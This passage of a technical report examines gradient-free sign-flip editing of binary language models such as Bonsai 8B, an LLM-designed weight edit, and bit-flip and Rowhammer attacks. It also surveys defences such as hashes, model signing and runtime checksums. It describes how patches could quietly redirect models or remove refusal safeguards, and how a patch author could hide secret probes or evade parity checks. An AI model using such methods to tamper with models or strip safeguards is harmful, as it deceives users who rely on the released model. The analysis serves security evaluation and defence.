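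A binary model can't take an averaged step, because the average of several lists of sign flips is not itself a list of sign flips. A program can instead let the candidates vote on each sign, which is what NodeNestor, in *BitES*, tried. The open-source project converted a 354-million-weight model, LFM2.5-350M, to the same format as Bonsai. NodeNestor then trained it with gradients and continued without them:

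| Stage | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original 16-bit model | 158 |
| Binary version, before training | about 950,000 |
| After training with gradients | 596 |
| After tuning the scales, three rounds | 460 |
| After searching for sign flips | 456 |
| After tuning the scales again | 454 |

NodeNestor reports that the search improved perplexity by 34%, but this is measured from 692, the perplexity of a different starting model. Measured from the actual starting perplexity of 596, the fall is 142 points, or 24%. Changes to the scales account for 138 of those points (97%), and changes to the signs account for the other four.

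The vote on signs failed because almost no sign received more than one vote. Each of the 32 candidates flipped a given sign with a probability of 5 in 10 million, or about 177 signs per candidate. The expected number of votes on any one sign was

32 × 0.0000005 = 0.000016.

There were 496 pairs of candidates, so the expected number of signs in the whole model that two candidates both flipped was 354,000,000 × 496 × 0.0000005² ≈ 0.04. Most rounds had no such sign.

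A single vote is weak evidence about a flip, since it is the score of a candidate that made 176 other flips as well. If the flips have independent effects of similar size, the vote is right only about 52% of the time. The scales don't have this problem, because every candidate changes all 2.77 million of them slightly, so a population of 24 gives 24 measurements of each scale in every round.

NodeNestor suggests restricting the vote to about a million important signs. With the same population and number of flips per candidate, that would still give only 32 × 177 = 5,664 votes, or one for every 177 signs. The population or the number of flips per candidate would have to be several hundred times larger for each sign to receive a few votes.

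However, a set of flips can be useful even if nobody knows which of them helped. NodeNestor's later search flipped 300 signs at a time, kept the sets that lowered the loss, and reduced perplexity from 460 to 456. The improvement in BitES was under 1% in a single run, measured on about 4,000 tokens, so it may not be repeatable. Bankai and Neagari search the same way, except that each set is a row or a weight group.

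The large contribution from the scales may not carry over to Bonsai either. NodeNestor's model was still poorly fitted when the tuning began, with nearly four times the original's perplexity, and even the final version produces what NodeNestor calls "word-soup". PrismML has presumably tuned Bonsai's scales far better. As with Bankai's logit gaps, a better score did not always mean better answers. Perplexity fell, but the binary model's top choice matched the original model's 29.5% of the time after the search, down from 33.6% before it.

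### An edit designed by another language model

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without using gradients (*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*). Astra changed 0.016% of the model's weights, and its MATH-500 score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Most of the gain came from stopping the model from repeating itself. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, notes that 93% of the unedited model's answers hit the 32,768-token limit, often after repeating the same few lines. With Astra's edit, only 33% did. The instruction-following score rose from 21% to 62%, presumably for the same reason. Astra could not meaningfully improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeats itself.

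Barry reconstructed the edit from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, with one productive and one repetitive piece of reasoning in each pair. It ran them through the model and subtracted the average internal state on the productive texts from the average on the repetitive ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction u in which the model's state moves when it starts to loop. Astra then edited columns of the down matrix in two MLP blocks:

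new column = w − α (u · w) u.

The product u · w measures how far a column pushes the model towards looping. At α = 1, the push disappears. At α = 2, it keeps its original size but has the opposite sign, so the edit is a sign flip confined to one direction. Astra settled on α = 6 for 64 columns in each block. Each column has 1,024 weights, for a total of 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072.

The direction of the edit mattered a great deal. On practice problems, the unedited model scored about 9%. Editing every column with α = 1 raised the score to 33%, and the final edit reached 55%. A random direction gave 12.5%, as one might expect if useful changes are rare near a model this small.

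Takehi and colleagues say Astra edits the weights "natively". Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that they use one description for different experiments. In some, Astra worked from raw numbers alone, but those networks had only 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For the Qwen edit, Astra wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Honnibal doesn't dispute the improvement, and compares it to work a human engineer could do.

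Later analyses support this reading. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, show that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's internal state in a chosen direction while it runs. According to Barry, Astra found the direction in 15 minutes, then spent about eight hours choosing the columns and the strength by trial and error. Barry replaced the trial and error with a linear program, a standard optimisation method, which took a few minutes. The resulting edit changed 16,291 weights and scored 51.7% on MATH-500, against 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same tests. When a simple repetition detector supplied the direction, so that no language model was involved, the score was 47.8%.

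Astra can produce working weights for some small networks in a single reply. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) found in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* that its networks played the game Breakout well, but these networks encode a short set of rules that Astra could have written as a program. On handwritten digits, where no such program exists, its networks averaged 50% accuracy, compared with 82% for choosing the digit whose average picture is closest to the image. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark that limits trial and error, likewise concludes that current models can't yet repair weights precisely without collateral damage.

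### The gradient baseline

Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, supplied the comparison missing from the original work by training only the weights with the largest gradients, using the small Qwen model's own correct solutions as examples. These edits changed 140 to 139,750 weights and took two to nine minutes on one graphics card. With output limited to 4,096 tokens, they raised the MATH-500 score from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%.

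Syed's edit gave a higher share of answers that were both finished and correct at every limit up to 16,000 tokens, with 39.5% against 6.7% for Astra's edit at 4,000. At 32,000 tokens Astra's edit was ahead, with 52.1% against about 45.6%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's gave 62.2%. So the search without gradients found an improvement that this gradient method missed, although Syed's training examples were ordinary correct solutions and a different training set might have closed the gap.

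The gradient was most useful for choosing which weights to edit. When Syed edited 1,398 random positions instead, the model scored 16.3%, barely better than with no edit. The large gradients were concentrated on the weights that multiply one nearly constant number in each of the first three layers. Changing weights that multiply a constant has the same effect as adding a constant, and Syed could match the accuracy of such an edit by adding three fixed vectors to the model's internal state, without changing any weights.

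### Gradients and binary weights

A binary file could not store most of these edits. If a column of 4,096 weights, the length in Bonsai 8B, were no more aligned with u than expected by chance, Astra's formula at α = 6 would change a typical weight by about 6/64, or 9% of its size. That would not flip the weight's sign, so rounding to binary would erase the change. Columns strongly aligned with u would change more, but most of their signs would probably stay the same too.

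Sign search isn't the only remaining option, although Saravanan suggests it is. NodeNestor trained an already converted binary model using a straight-through estimator, which updates a finer-grained copy of the weights and computes the gradient as if the rounding weren't there. This doesn't require PrismML's own copy, because anyone could create a new one for Bonsai 8B by starting every weight at plus or minus its scale.

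The method can make a model worse. When NodeNestor applied it again after tuning the scales, perplexity rose from 585 to 808, apparently because the new signs no longer suited the scales. Its memory use would also be a problem for most Bonsai users. With the common Adam optimiser and 32-bit numbers, training needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 131 GB for Bonsai 8B, compared with about 5 GB for Bankai's search.

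Methods that leave the signs alone need much less space. Three fixed vectors for Bonsai 8B, like the ones Syed added to Qwen, would take 3 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 25 KB. Low-rank adapters also leave the signs alone. They add the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix and train only the thin matrices, so the optimiser doesn't have to track billions of weights. Very small adapters can be enough for a full-precision model. Cendra and colleagues cite the TinyLoRA result, in which a Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers. But the software running the model must support these additions, whereas a model with an XOR patch runs in any program that could run the original.

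Gradients could also improve the search for sign flips. A program can estimate how a small flip would change the average gap from ∂G/∂w, the gap's slope for each weight in the group. One backward pass per probe supplies the slopes for all 42.5 million groups in Bonsai 8B's MLP matrices, whereas Neagari's longest searches tried 1,000 groups. The program could add up the slopes within each group as it went and store only the totals, about 170 MB at 32 bits each, instead of a gradient for every weight. It would then test the most promising groups by flipping them, since the estimate becomes unreliable for large changes.

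A search guided this way would produce the same kind of patch as Neagari's and is the natural baseline for both projects. Without that comparison, the main demonstrated advantage of searching without gradients is that it works with software that can only run a model, on a computer without enough memory to train one.

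## Tamper-resistance: evidence from bit-flip attacks

A search that runs on a laptop can be used as easily to damage a model as to improve it, because the user decides which answers count as correct. How much this matters depends on what access an attacker has to the weights.

### Three kinds of access

Someone who has the file has the most freedom to change the model. Anyone can download Bonsai 8B and flip as many signs as they like, fine-tune it using one of the workarounds for binary weights, or replace it with another model. No number format prevents this. These changes require only time and skill, and Bankai's arithmetic search took 7.5 minutes.

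Someone who alters the file on its way to users can also change every bit, but has to avoid being noticed. Third parties such as thoddnn and OsaurusAI already repost and convert Bonsai files, and a dishonest one could add a patch. A sign patch would be hard to spot from the outside because it doesn't change the file's size or the model's speed. Neagari's five patches together moved none of the four benchmark scores by more than 0.8 points. The penalty for harming control probes would also help hide a malicious change.

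The weakest attacker can't write to the model file and can only disturb the copy in memory while the model is running. The usual method is Rowhammer. Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and a program that reads one row of memory over and over can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. The program needs no permission to write to those rows, so it can alter another user's model on the same machine. However, it can flip only the bits in weak memory cells, which are rare.

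Rowhammer matters mostly on shared servers. On a phone or laptop, a malicious program that can already write to the model's file doesn't need it. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, also list malware with control of the operating system, compromised firmware, and peripherals that write directly to memory. Attackers with that much control can usually choose which bits to change and how many, so they have about as much freedom as someone who has the file.

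### How many bits each attacker can change

Bankai's three patches reverse 286,720, 294,912 and 380,928 signs. Neagari's patches are smaller, and the one that changed the model's extracted text probably reverses between 26,000 and 141,000. Attackers who flip bits in memory usually aim for a few dozen flips at most. Even one of Neagari's group flips, which rarely changes an answer by itself, reverses more bits than most of those attacks do in total.

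Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, simulated attacks on memory in which as few as one bit in 100 million can flip. At that rate, the 1.15 GB Bonsai 8B would have about 92 such bits. Other memory is more vulnerable, and attackers can partly control which cells a model occupies. That helps them flip a few chosen bits, but a single Bankai row flip requires changing 4,096 particular bits.

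The published patches are therefore mainly a file-editing risk. However, redirecting a binary model may not always take hundreds of thousands of flips. Saravanan and Benjamin reversed whole rows and groups because these are convenient units to search, and they didn't try to minimise the number of flips. Many of the flips in a row probably contribute nothing to the patch or work against it.

### Binary weights as a defence

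Binary weights once looked like good protection against bit-flip attacks. Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *RA-BNN*, described them as the most effective defence found up to then. They attacked ResNet-20, a small image classifier, using gradients to choose the bits, and counted how many flips reduced its accuracy to about 10%, the level of guessing among ten classes:

| Version of ResNet-20 | Accuracy before the attack | Flips needed |
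|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights | 92.7% | 28 |
| Binary weights | 89.0% | 89 |
| Binary weights and activations | 82.3% | 1,080 |

Bonsai's weights are binary but its activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) are not, so the relevant figure is 89 flips. That is about three times the number the 8-bit network needed, compared with 39 times for the fully binary network.

A factor of about three is roughly what one would expect from the number formats. In a layer with tens of thousands of normally distributed weights, the largest is about four standard deviations from zero. The 8-bit format therefore has to cover about four standard deviations on each side of zero, and flipping a weight's top bit moves it by half the range, or about four standard deviations. If a binary layer's scale equals the average size of its weights, a sign flip moves a weight by 1.6 standard deviations.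 The 8-bit flip is 2.5 times as large, so an attacker should need a few times as many flips to do the same damage to a binary network.

An attacker may also want to redirect a model without destroying it. A year earlier, Rakin, He and colleagues (2020), in *T-BFA*, had tested three such attacks on the same kind of classifier:

| Goal of the attack | Flips, 8-bit weights | Flips, binary weights | Success rate, binary weights |
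|---|---|---|---|
| Put all images in one class | 5.2 | 35.5 | 100% |
| Move one class into another | 4.4 | 17 | 100% |
| The same, while keeping other classes correct | 3.6 | 16 | 98.4% |

Attacks on binary weights needed about four to seven times as many flips, but nearly all of them still succeeded. The last of the three attacks is the closest to Bankai because it combines a target with a penalty for changing anything else. It was also less noticeable in the binary network, which kept 73.0% accuracy on the other classes, compared with 66.3% for the 8-bit network.

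ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 weights, so 16 flips change one weight in 17,000. Bankai's arithmetic patch changes a similar share, one MLP weight in about 18,400, but it flips 18,000 times as many bits. Flip counts from a small image classifier are therefore a poor guide to how many flips a large binary model would need.

The same study offers some evidence about PrismML's newer ternary models. Rakin and colleagues also attacked a 2-bit version of ResNet-20, which rounds every weight to minus one step, zero or plus one step. As in Ternary Bonsai, this leaves a fourth, unused code that a bit flip could reach. The three attacks needed 37.6, 17.6 and 19.6 flips on average, about the same as for binary weights, so allowing zero as a weight value did little to change the network's resistance.

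### Five flips in a binary network

Newer evidence makes binary weights look much less protective. Galil and colleagues developed a method that chooses bits without any data and without running the model. They tried it on a binarised ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, trained with the RA-BNN recipe:

| Sign flips | Loss of accuracy, relative to the start |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% |
| 2 | 12.9% |
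| 3 | 60.7% |
| 5 | 90.4% |
| 10 | 96.5% |

These losses are relative to the network's starting accuracy, so if it had started at 60%, five flips would have left it at about 6%. Galil and colleagues conclude that binarisation alone "offers negligible protection".

This is hard to reconcile with the earlier results. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the *RA-BNN* network still had 37.1% accuracy after 5,000 flips, down from 60.9%. Rakin and colleagues chose those flips using gradients. A method that never runs the model seems unlikely to find far more damaging bits among the same binary weights.

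One possible explanation is that the two attacks changed different kinds of numbers. A binarised network still contains some ordinary floating-point numbers, such as those that adjust the average and spread of each layer's output, and these also have sign bits. Galil and colleagues don't report which parameters held the five bits, or the network's accuracy before the attack. If some of the bits were in the floating-point numbers, the result would show a weakness of binarised networks but not of binary weights. Repeating the test with flips restricted to the binary weights would show whether those weights are vulnerable too. The result is one small table for one image classifier, and it is stronger evidence against relying on binarisation for protection than about the effect of flipping Bonsai's signs.

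### Why random flips miss the problem

Galil and colleagues also found that up to 100,000 random sign flips did no consistent harm to many image classifiers. This is compatible with a collapse after five chosen flips if only a few bits are critical.

Saravanan's random-flip test, which used up to 500,000 flips, provides a good deal of evidence about accidental damage to the signs but almost none about deliberate damage. Suppose 1,000 of the 5.4 billion sign bits in Bonsai 8B's MLP matrices were so important that flipping any one of them would ruin the model. Half a million random flips would hit 500,000 × 1,000 / 5.4 billion ≈ 0.09 of them on average and would miss all of them 91% of the time, while an attacker who knew where they were would need only one flip.

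Nobody has shown that Bonsai has any such critical signs, and there is some reason to expect fewer than in a 16-bit model. Ren, Paria and colleagues (2026) found in *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* that every model they examined had a few columns containing one weight about a hundred times too large for their compressed format to represent well alongside its neighbours. Reversing the sign of such a weight changes the output enormously. All 128 weights in a binary group have the same magnitude, so none can be much larger than the rest of its group.

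Some inputs can still be unusually large. The signs that multiply the largest inputs are probably the most sensitive in a binary model, as they were in Lei's tests on TinyLlama, but how sensitive they are has to be measured.

### Language models and attacks without gradients

Large language models turned out to be no safer than image classifiers, despite having thousands of times as many weights. Like Bankai, some of the attacks on them work without gradients. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, needed only a public model with the same architecture as the target and a public set of questions. These are their results on models with 4-bit weights, where guessing would score 25%:

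| Model | Flips | MMLU before | MMLU after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 39.5% | 23.5% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3 | 41.4% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12 | 50.1% | 23.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 24 | 56.9% | 22.9% |

The same flips also reduced scores on several tests not used in the search to near guessing, and raised Llama 2 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13.8 to 665. Avoiding gradients cut the estimated memory for an 8-billion-weight model from 68 GB to 34 GB, the same sort of advantage that lets Bankai run on a laptop.

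Most of these attacks only break the model, which is useful for sabotage but easy for users to notice. Almalky and colleagues also tried to steer three 8-bit models towards one answer option in a multiple-choice test, this time using the test questions to guide the search. With 2 to 10 flips, the attack's success rate rose from 17–26% to at least 90%. The change isn't subtle, but the experiment shows that a search without gradients can redirect answers by flipping very few bits. The much larger size of Bankai's patches may reflect its search method more than the number of flips needed.

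Galil and colleagues applied their method to three language models with floating-point weights, measuring accuracy on 50 mathematics problems. Two sign flips reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B's accuracy from 78% to 0%, and the model repeated the same sentence over and over. Qwen3-4B collapsed after 14 flips and an 8-billion-weight Nemotron model after 32. By comparison, 100 random flips in the early layers lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by six points, or three problems.

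The number of flips needed to damage a model depends heavily on the model and on how the bits are chosen. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in Llama-2-7B one at a time. None of the 64 bits chosen by Galil and colleagues' data-free method lowered accuracy by 10% or more, while all 64 chosen by a method that uses real text did. On Mistral-7B, 62 of the 64 bits chosen using real text cut accuracy by half or more, but on Gemma-2-2B none of the bits chosen this way cut it by 10% or more.

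These results don't refute Galil and colleagues' findings, since their method also needed several flips together to break the two smaller models. Wang and colleagues also used 8-bit weights, and flipping the sign bit of an 8-bit integer doesn't simply reverse the weight's sign. But the differences are a reason not to use one model's flip count to estimate another's, especially a binary model's.

Wang and colleagues also found that damaging positions carry over to related models. All 64 bits that the text-based method chose on Llama-2-7B cut accuracy by at least half in three image-and-text models built on it. An attacker has an even easier task with Bonsai 8B, because every faithful copy of the release contains the same bits, so a patch that works on one copy will work on all of them.

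### Damage from one bit in a GGUF file

The most dramatic claims concern single bit flips in GGUF, the file format that Neagari edits. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* that one flipped bit reduced a language model's accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. After gaining remote access to a running computer, they flipped the bit in as little as 31.7 seconds. Their search partly relies on gradients.

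The 0% result is a worst case. In the paper's comparison of different parts of the file, flips in the weights left average accuracies between 18% and 38%. The paper describes the test groups as undergoing "500-bit flip units", so it isn't clear that all the averages are for single flips. A quantised GGUF file contains short weight codes and separate scales, but the experiments treat the weights as one long string of 16-bit numbers, so they can't show whether the codes or the scales are more vulnerable.

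Even so, other work makes collapse from a single flip quite believable. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, used gradients to attack seven language models on two benchmarks each. One flip was enough in 11 of the 14 cases when they could change only the 8-bit weights, and in all 14 when they could also change the numbers the software leaves in floating point.

None of these language models had binary weights. The last result still matters for Bonsai, because Bonsai also keeps some numbers at higher precision.

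### Are the 16-bit numbers a weaker point?

In Bonsai 8B, most of the higher-precision numbers are scales. The model has about 64 million of them, and they take up 11% of the file.

A damaged scale can do far more harm than a damaged sign. In a group with a scale of 0.02, reversing one sign changes one weight by 0.04. Flipping one bit of the scale's exponent can multiply the scale by as much as 65,536, which would turn all 128 weights into plus or minus 1,311. With inputs of about 1, the group's contribution to its row would rise from around 0.2 to around 15,000. In a down row, that number would go into the running description of that position in the text. RMSNorm would then shrink the description's list of 4,096 numbers to its usual length, leaving the other 4,095 close to zero.

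That is a calculation, and nobody has published the experiment on Bonsai. The calculation agrees with Galil and colleagues' results from flipping exponent bits in floating-point weights. One chosen flip in the early layers reduced all three of their language models to 0% accuracy, and a single random exponent flip reduced Qwen3-30B-A3B to 6%. Saravanan's random test changed only sign bits, so it didn't cover exponent flips. About one bit in 29 of Bonsai's packed weight data is in the exponent of a scale.

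*Rotated Robustness* identifies scales as a separate target for attacks on quantised models and cites evidence that existing protections for critical bits don't stop attacks on scales. Its own defence covers only 8-bit weights and leaves out the scales.

For someone who wants to redirect the model quietly, the scale's own sign bit is more interesting than its exponent. Making the scale negative reverses all 128 weights at once, which has exactly the same effect as one of Neagari's group flips. This reduces the number of changed bits considerably:

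| Patch | Bits changed through the weights' signs | Bits changed through the scales' signs |
|---|---|---|
| Bankai, arithmetic | 294,912 | 2,304 |
| Bankai, calculus with 60 probes | 380,928 | 2,976 |
| Neagari, text extraction | about 26,000–141,000 | about 200–1,100 |

These figures are for the GGUF format. The MLX version would need twice as many flips, because both the scale and the stored bias have to change sign. The totals are still well above the few dozen flips that attackers aim for when they target memory, so the published patches remain mainly a risk to files. But the margin is a factor of tens or hundreds, rather than the thousands suggested by counting weight signs alone. Negative scales should at least be easy to spot, since PrismML's format doesn't need them.

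Sharing one stored number among many weights might make tampering easier to detect. Ren and colleagues propose a compressed format in which eight weights depend on one stored seed, and argue that a corrupted seed would be easier to notice because it disturbs all eight. They measured how far the damage spreads but didn't test whether anyone would detect it. The argument is also weaker for a patch tuned to leave most answers unchanged than for crude damage.

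Scales may not be the weakest point either. A scale affects one group of weights in one row, but a normalisation weight multiplies one entry of RMSNorm's output, which is an input to every row of the matrices that follow. Abumandour and colleagues attacked normalisation weights and other small high-precision parts of ten models, including four language models in 8-bit GGUF format. They used no gradients or data and didn't know the values of the weights. When they could choose where to flip bits, between 81.5% and 100% of their runs reduced the model to guessing, and the median successful run took at most 24 flips.

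They then ran the attack on a real server with a standard protection against Rowhammer. Every model's median accuracy fell to within 2.2 points of guessing. In ResNet18, one random flip in the high-precision parts typically lowered accuracy by 75 points, while one in the 8-bit weights typically caused no loss. Changing the number of bits per weight made little difference, and at least 94.6% of runs still succeeded.

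Abumandour and colleagues didn't attack block scales or a binary language model, but their results probably apply to Bonsai's normalisation weights. With the usual two sets per layer and one more at the end, the model would have about 300,000 of them. At 16 bits each, they would make up only 0.05% of the file. Reducing the other weights to one bit does nothing to protect them. **The strongest evidence so far therefore suggests that the signs are among the safer parts of a binary model, at least against someone who can flip only a few bits and wants to break it.**

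### Safeguards in open-weight models

Work on open-weight models usually uses "tamper-resistance" more narrowly, to mean whether a safeguard, such as refusing harmful requests, survives deliberate changes to the weights. The standard test is to fine-tune the model and see how quickly the safeguard fails. The TamperBench benchmark uses fine-tuning and attacks on a model's internal representations. Neither it nor any similar evaluation appears to cover binary models or edits found without gradients.

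The binary format makes direct fine-tuning awkward, which could make a binary model look more tamper-resistant in such a test than it is. An attacker could instead fine-tune a higher-precision copy of the weights or train a small adapter. Someone who only wants a capable model without safeguards could fine-tune Qwen3-8B instead of Bonsai. A fair evaluation would have to include these options as well as sign search, and compare the time and computing each takes.

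Bit flips can affect safeguards in other formats. In *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025) found that flips can weaken the safety training of quantised language models, though generally less easily than at 16 bits.

It is not known whether a sign search could remove a safeguard from Bonsai. Saravanan, Benjamin, NodeNestor, and Salloum and Ali all searched for sign changes, but none tested whether such changes could remove a safeguard. The search does not depend on the subject of the probes, so nothing in its design prevents it from being used this way.

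The existing results are mixed. Neagari's text-extraction patch helped only with legal and medical prompts, like the two it was built on, which suggests that a small patch might change a few refusals and leave the rest alone. But Astra's edit to a small Qwen model greatly reduced repetition across a whole benchmark, so small edits can change some broad behaviors. It isn't known whether refusals in Bonsai would respond more like text extraction or repetition.

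A useful first experiment would be to measure how often Bonsai 8B refuses a standard set of harmful requests with and without the mathematics and editing patches that Saravanan and Benjamin have already published. This wouldn't require searching for harmful behaviour. If the patched model refused fewer requests, it would show that patches made for harmless purposes can weaken a safeguard by accident. Finding no drop would still leave open whether a deliberate attack could succeed.

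## Defences and verification steps

A user who downloads Bonsai 8B can find out whether the file contains a sign patch without knowing what the patch does. The check is easy if the user has a trusted copy or fingerprint of the original, and much harder otherwise.

### Bankai's own safeguards

Saravanan acknowledges that the search could be used to insert "subtle malicious behavioral changes" and proposes three safeguards. Each patch is a readable list, or manifest, of the flipped rows. Users can count the bits that differ between the original and patched weights (the Hamming distance) and confirm that this count matches the manifest. Each patch should also come with a record of who made it and which fitness function and probes they used.

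The manifest lets a user remove a patch or see whether two patches overlap. It doesn't show what the patch does, since nobody can tell from "layer 2, gate, row 5414" which answers will change. Nothing ensures that the file matches the manifest, and someone who secretly alters the model can rewrite the manifest too.

Counting the differing bits catches some mismatches. The calculus patch built from 60 probes lists 93 rows, so the patched file should differ from the original in 380,928 bits. An extra flipped row would raise the count, but a file with 93 other rows flipped would pass. A better check is to apply the manifest to a clean copy of the model and compare the result with the patched file bit by bit. Any difference is a change the author didn't declare.

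The comparison has to cover the whole file, because comparing only the weights' sign bits would miss changes to the scales. Benjamin's patching program can apply both sign patches and scale patches in one run, and flipping a scale's own sign bit reverses the sign of every weight in its group.

The record of probes is the only safeguard that concerns the patch's purpose. If the manifest lists the flips in the order the search accepted them, a user can replay them and check that each one raises fitness on the stated probes. This would take about 21 minutes for the 93-row patch on Saravanan's computer, and it would expose a patch unrelated to its description.

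A careful attacker could still get every flip through the replay by adding secret probes to the search and keeping only flips that help with both the stated and the secret targets. Saravanan's search kept 31% of the flips it tried. If half of those also helped with the secret target, the attacker would keep about 15% of the flips tried. The published record would be accurate except for the missing probes.

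### Hashes

Most users don't want a patch and only need to know that they have the file PrismML released. They can check this with a cryptographic hash, commonly SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 32-byte fingerprint. Changing a single bit produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The hash covers the signs, scales and normalisation weights, and computing it for a 1.15 GB file takes seconds on a recent laptop.

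The user needs to get the correct hash from somewhere the attacker can't change. A hash on the same download page as the file is weak protection, because someone who can replace the file can probably replace the hash too.

A checksum stored inside the file is weaker still. infosave's *Bonsai-27B* offers a repackaged copy of PrismML's 27B model as a single file that "checks its own integrity". This can catch damage from a failing disk or an interrupted download. But if the check is an ordinary checksum, anyone who edits the weights can recompute it and store the new value, and the edited file will pass.

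Users also can't check a repackaged file against the publisher's hash, even if whoever repackaged it is honest. infosave's file is 4.75 GB and uses 1.5 bits per weight, so its hash can't match that of any PrismML file. infosave publishes the conversion command, so users can download PrismML's version, verify it, run the same conversion and compare the result with infosave's file. This works only if the converter produces identical files every time.

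### Signed models

A digital signature removes the need to get the hash from a trusted place. The publisher signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

The main standard for this is OMS, short for OpenSSF Model Signing, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Signing and checking a model takes four steps:

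1. The publisher's program computes a hash of every file in the release, including the configuration and the tokenizer as well as the weights.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest, signs the manifest and saves the result as a separate file.
3. The user's program checks the signature against the publisher's public key or identity.
4. It recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

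Applying any Bankai or Neagari patch to a signed model would make the last step fail.

Users also have to check who signed the model. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, in which the site automatically signs each model under the uploader's identity and records the signing in a public log. If a stranger uploaded a patched Bonsai, it would carry a valid signature in the stranger's name. The signature would protect only users who know that the signer should be PrismML.

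The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends that publishers sign a model's files, along with statements about how they made the model and how it scored on tests. A signed statement can still be false, but if it turns out to be, users know whom to stop trusting. A signed record of probes would help users of Bankai patches in the same way. A dishonest author could still leave out the secret probes, but couldn't later deny having published the record.

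The Coalition also points out that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication, so it recommends signing as early as possible. Outsiders can't check Bonsai for such a change because only PrismML can rebuild the file.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. The OpenSSF project released version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). NVIDIA reports that it has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 (*Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*). Red Hat offers the tool as a technology preview (*Model Transparency*), and the tool's October 2025 release was still labelled "alpha" (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025). OpenSSF lists Kaggle among the sites that have integrated OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), but describes the work there as an experiment in the same case study.

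NVIDIA tells users to download the public certificate from the NGC service, which also supplies the models. Someone who took over that service could therefore replace the model, the signature and the certificate together. Users would notice only if they had saved an earlier copy of the certificate, which new users would not have.

### Checking a random sample

If reading the whole file is too slow, a program can compare a random sample of weight groups with a trusted copy. Bankai's 93 flipped rows contain 93 × 32 = 2,976 groups, assuming that they are all gate or up rows, out of 42,467,328 groups in the MLP matrices. The chance that 10,000 randomly chosen groups include none of them is

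(1 − 2,976 / 42,467,328)^10,000 ≈ 0.50,

so the check finds the patch about half the time. A 95% chance requires about 42,700 groups, or one in every thousand. Smaller patches are much harder to find this way:

| Change | Groups affected | Chance of finding it with 10,000 groups | Groups needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankai, calculus with 60 probes | 2,976 | 50% | 42,700 |
| Neagari, editing | 469 | 10% | 270,000 |
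| Neagari, mathematics | 54 | 1.3% | 2.3 million |
| A single flipped bit | 1 | 0.02% | 40.3 million |

Sampling also saves less time than one would expect from these numbers. The 42,700 groups take up only 0.8 MB, but they are scattered, and computers usually read storage in blocks of at least 4,096 bytes. The program would therefore have to read about 160 MB, or 14% of the file.

Hashing the whole file detects all four changes with near certainty and requires only a trusted 32-byte hash, while sampling requires a trusted copy of the model. There is no good reason to sample a 1.15 GB model on a local disk. For much larger models, the Coalition suggests hashing parts of files separately. One hash for each of Bonsai 8B's 108 MLP matrices would take under 4 KB in total and would also show which matrix had changed.

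### Checksums while the model runs

The Coalition recommends verifying a model just before loading it, which leaves little time for someone to alter the file after the check. But a Rowhammer attack changes bits in memory after the model is loaded, which a hash of the file can't detect. Catching it requires repeated checks of the memory itself.

RADAR, an early defence for image classifiers, detects changed weights by storing a short signature for each group of weights. When a signature no longer matches, RADAR suppresses the whole group. *Rotated Robustness* reports tests of RADAR on eight language models with 8-bit weights, using groups of 512 weights. RADAR protected several of the models better against the first few chosen flips, but perplexity still rose above 100 within 100 flips on all eight.

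With random errors in three of every 10,000 bits, four models protected by RADAR each failed in all 1,000 trials, whereas the unprotected models failed in at most 3.4% of trials. A group of 512 eight-bit weights has 4,096 bits, so at this error rate about 71% of groups contain at least one flipped bit. Suppressing that many groups destroys a model. This method of recovery is therefore dangerous when errors are widespread, but a Rowhammer attack would change far fewer groups.

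Simple checksums can miss a Neagari flip, which reverses all 128 signs in a group at once. A parity bit records whether the number of 1s in a group is odd or even. A flip changes that number from k to 128 − k, which is odd exactly when k is odd, so a parity bit for each group would miss every complete group flip. Counting the 1s would catch most flips but miss those in groups with exactly 64 ones, about 7% of all groups if the signs are random.

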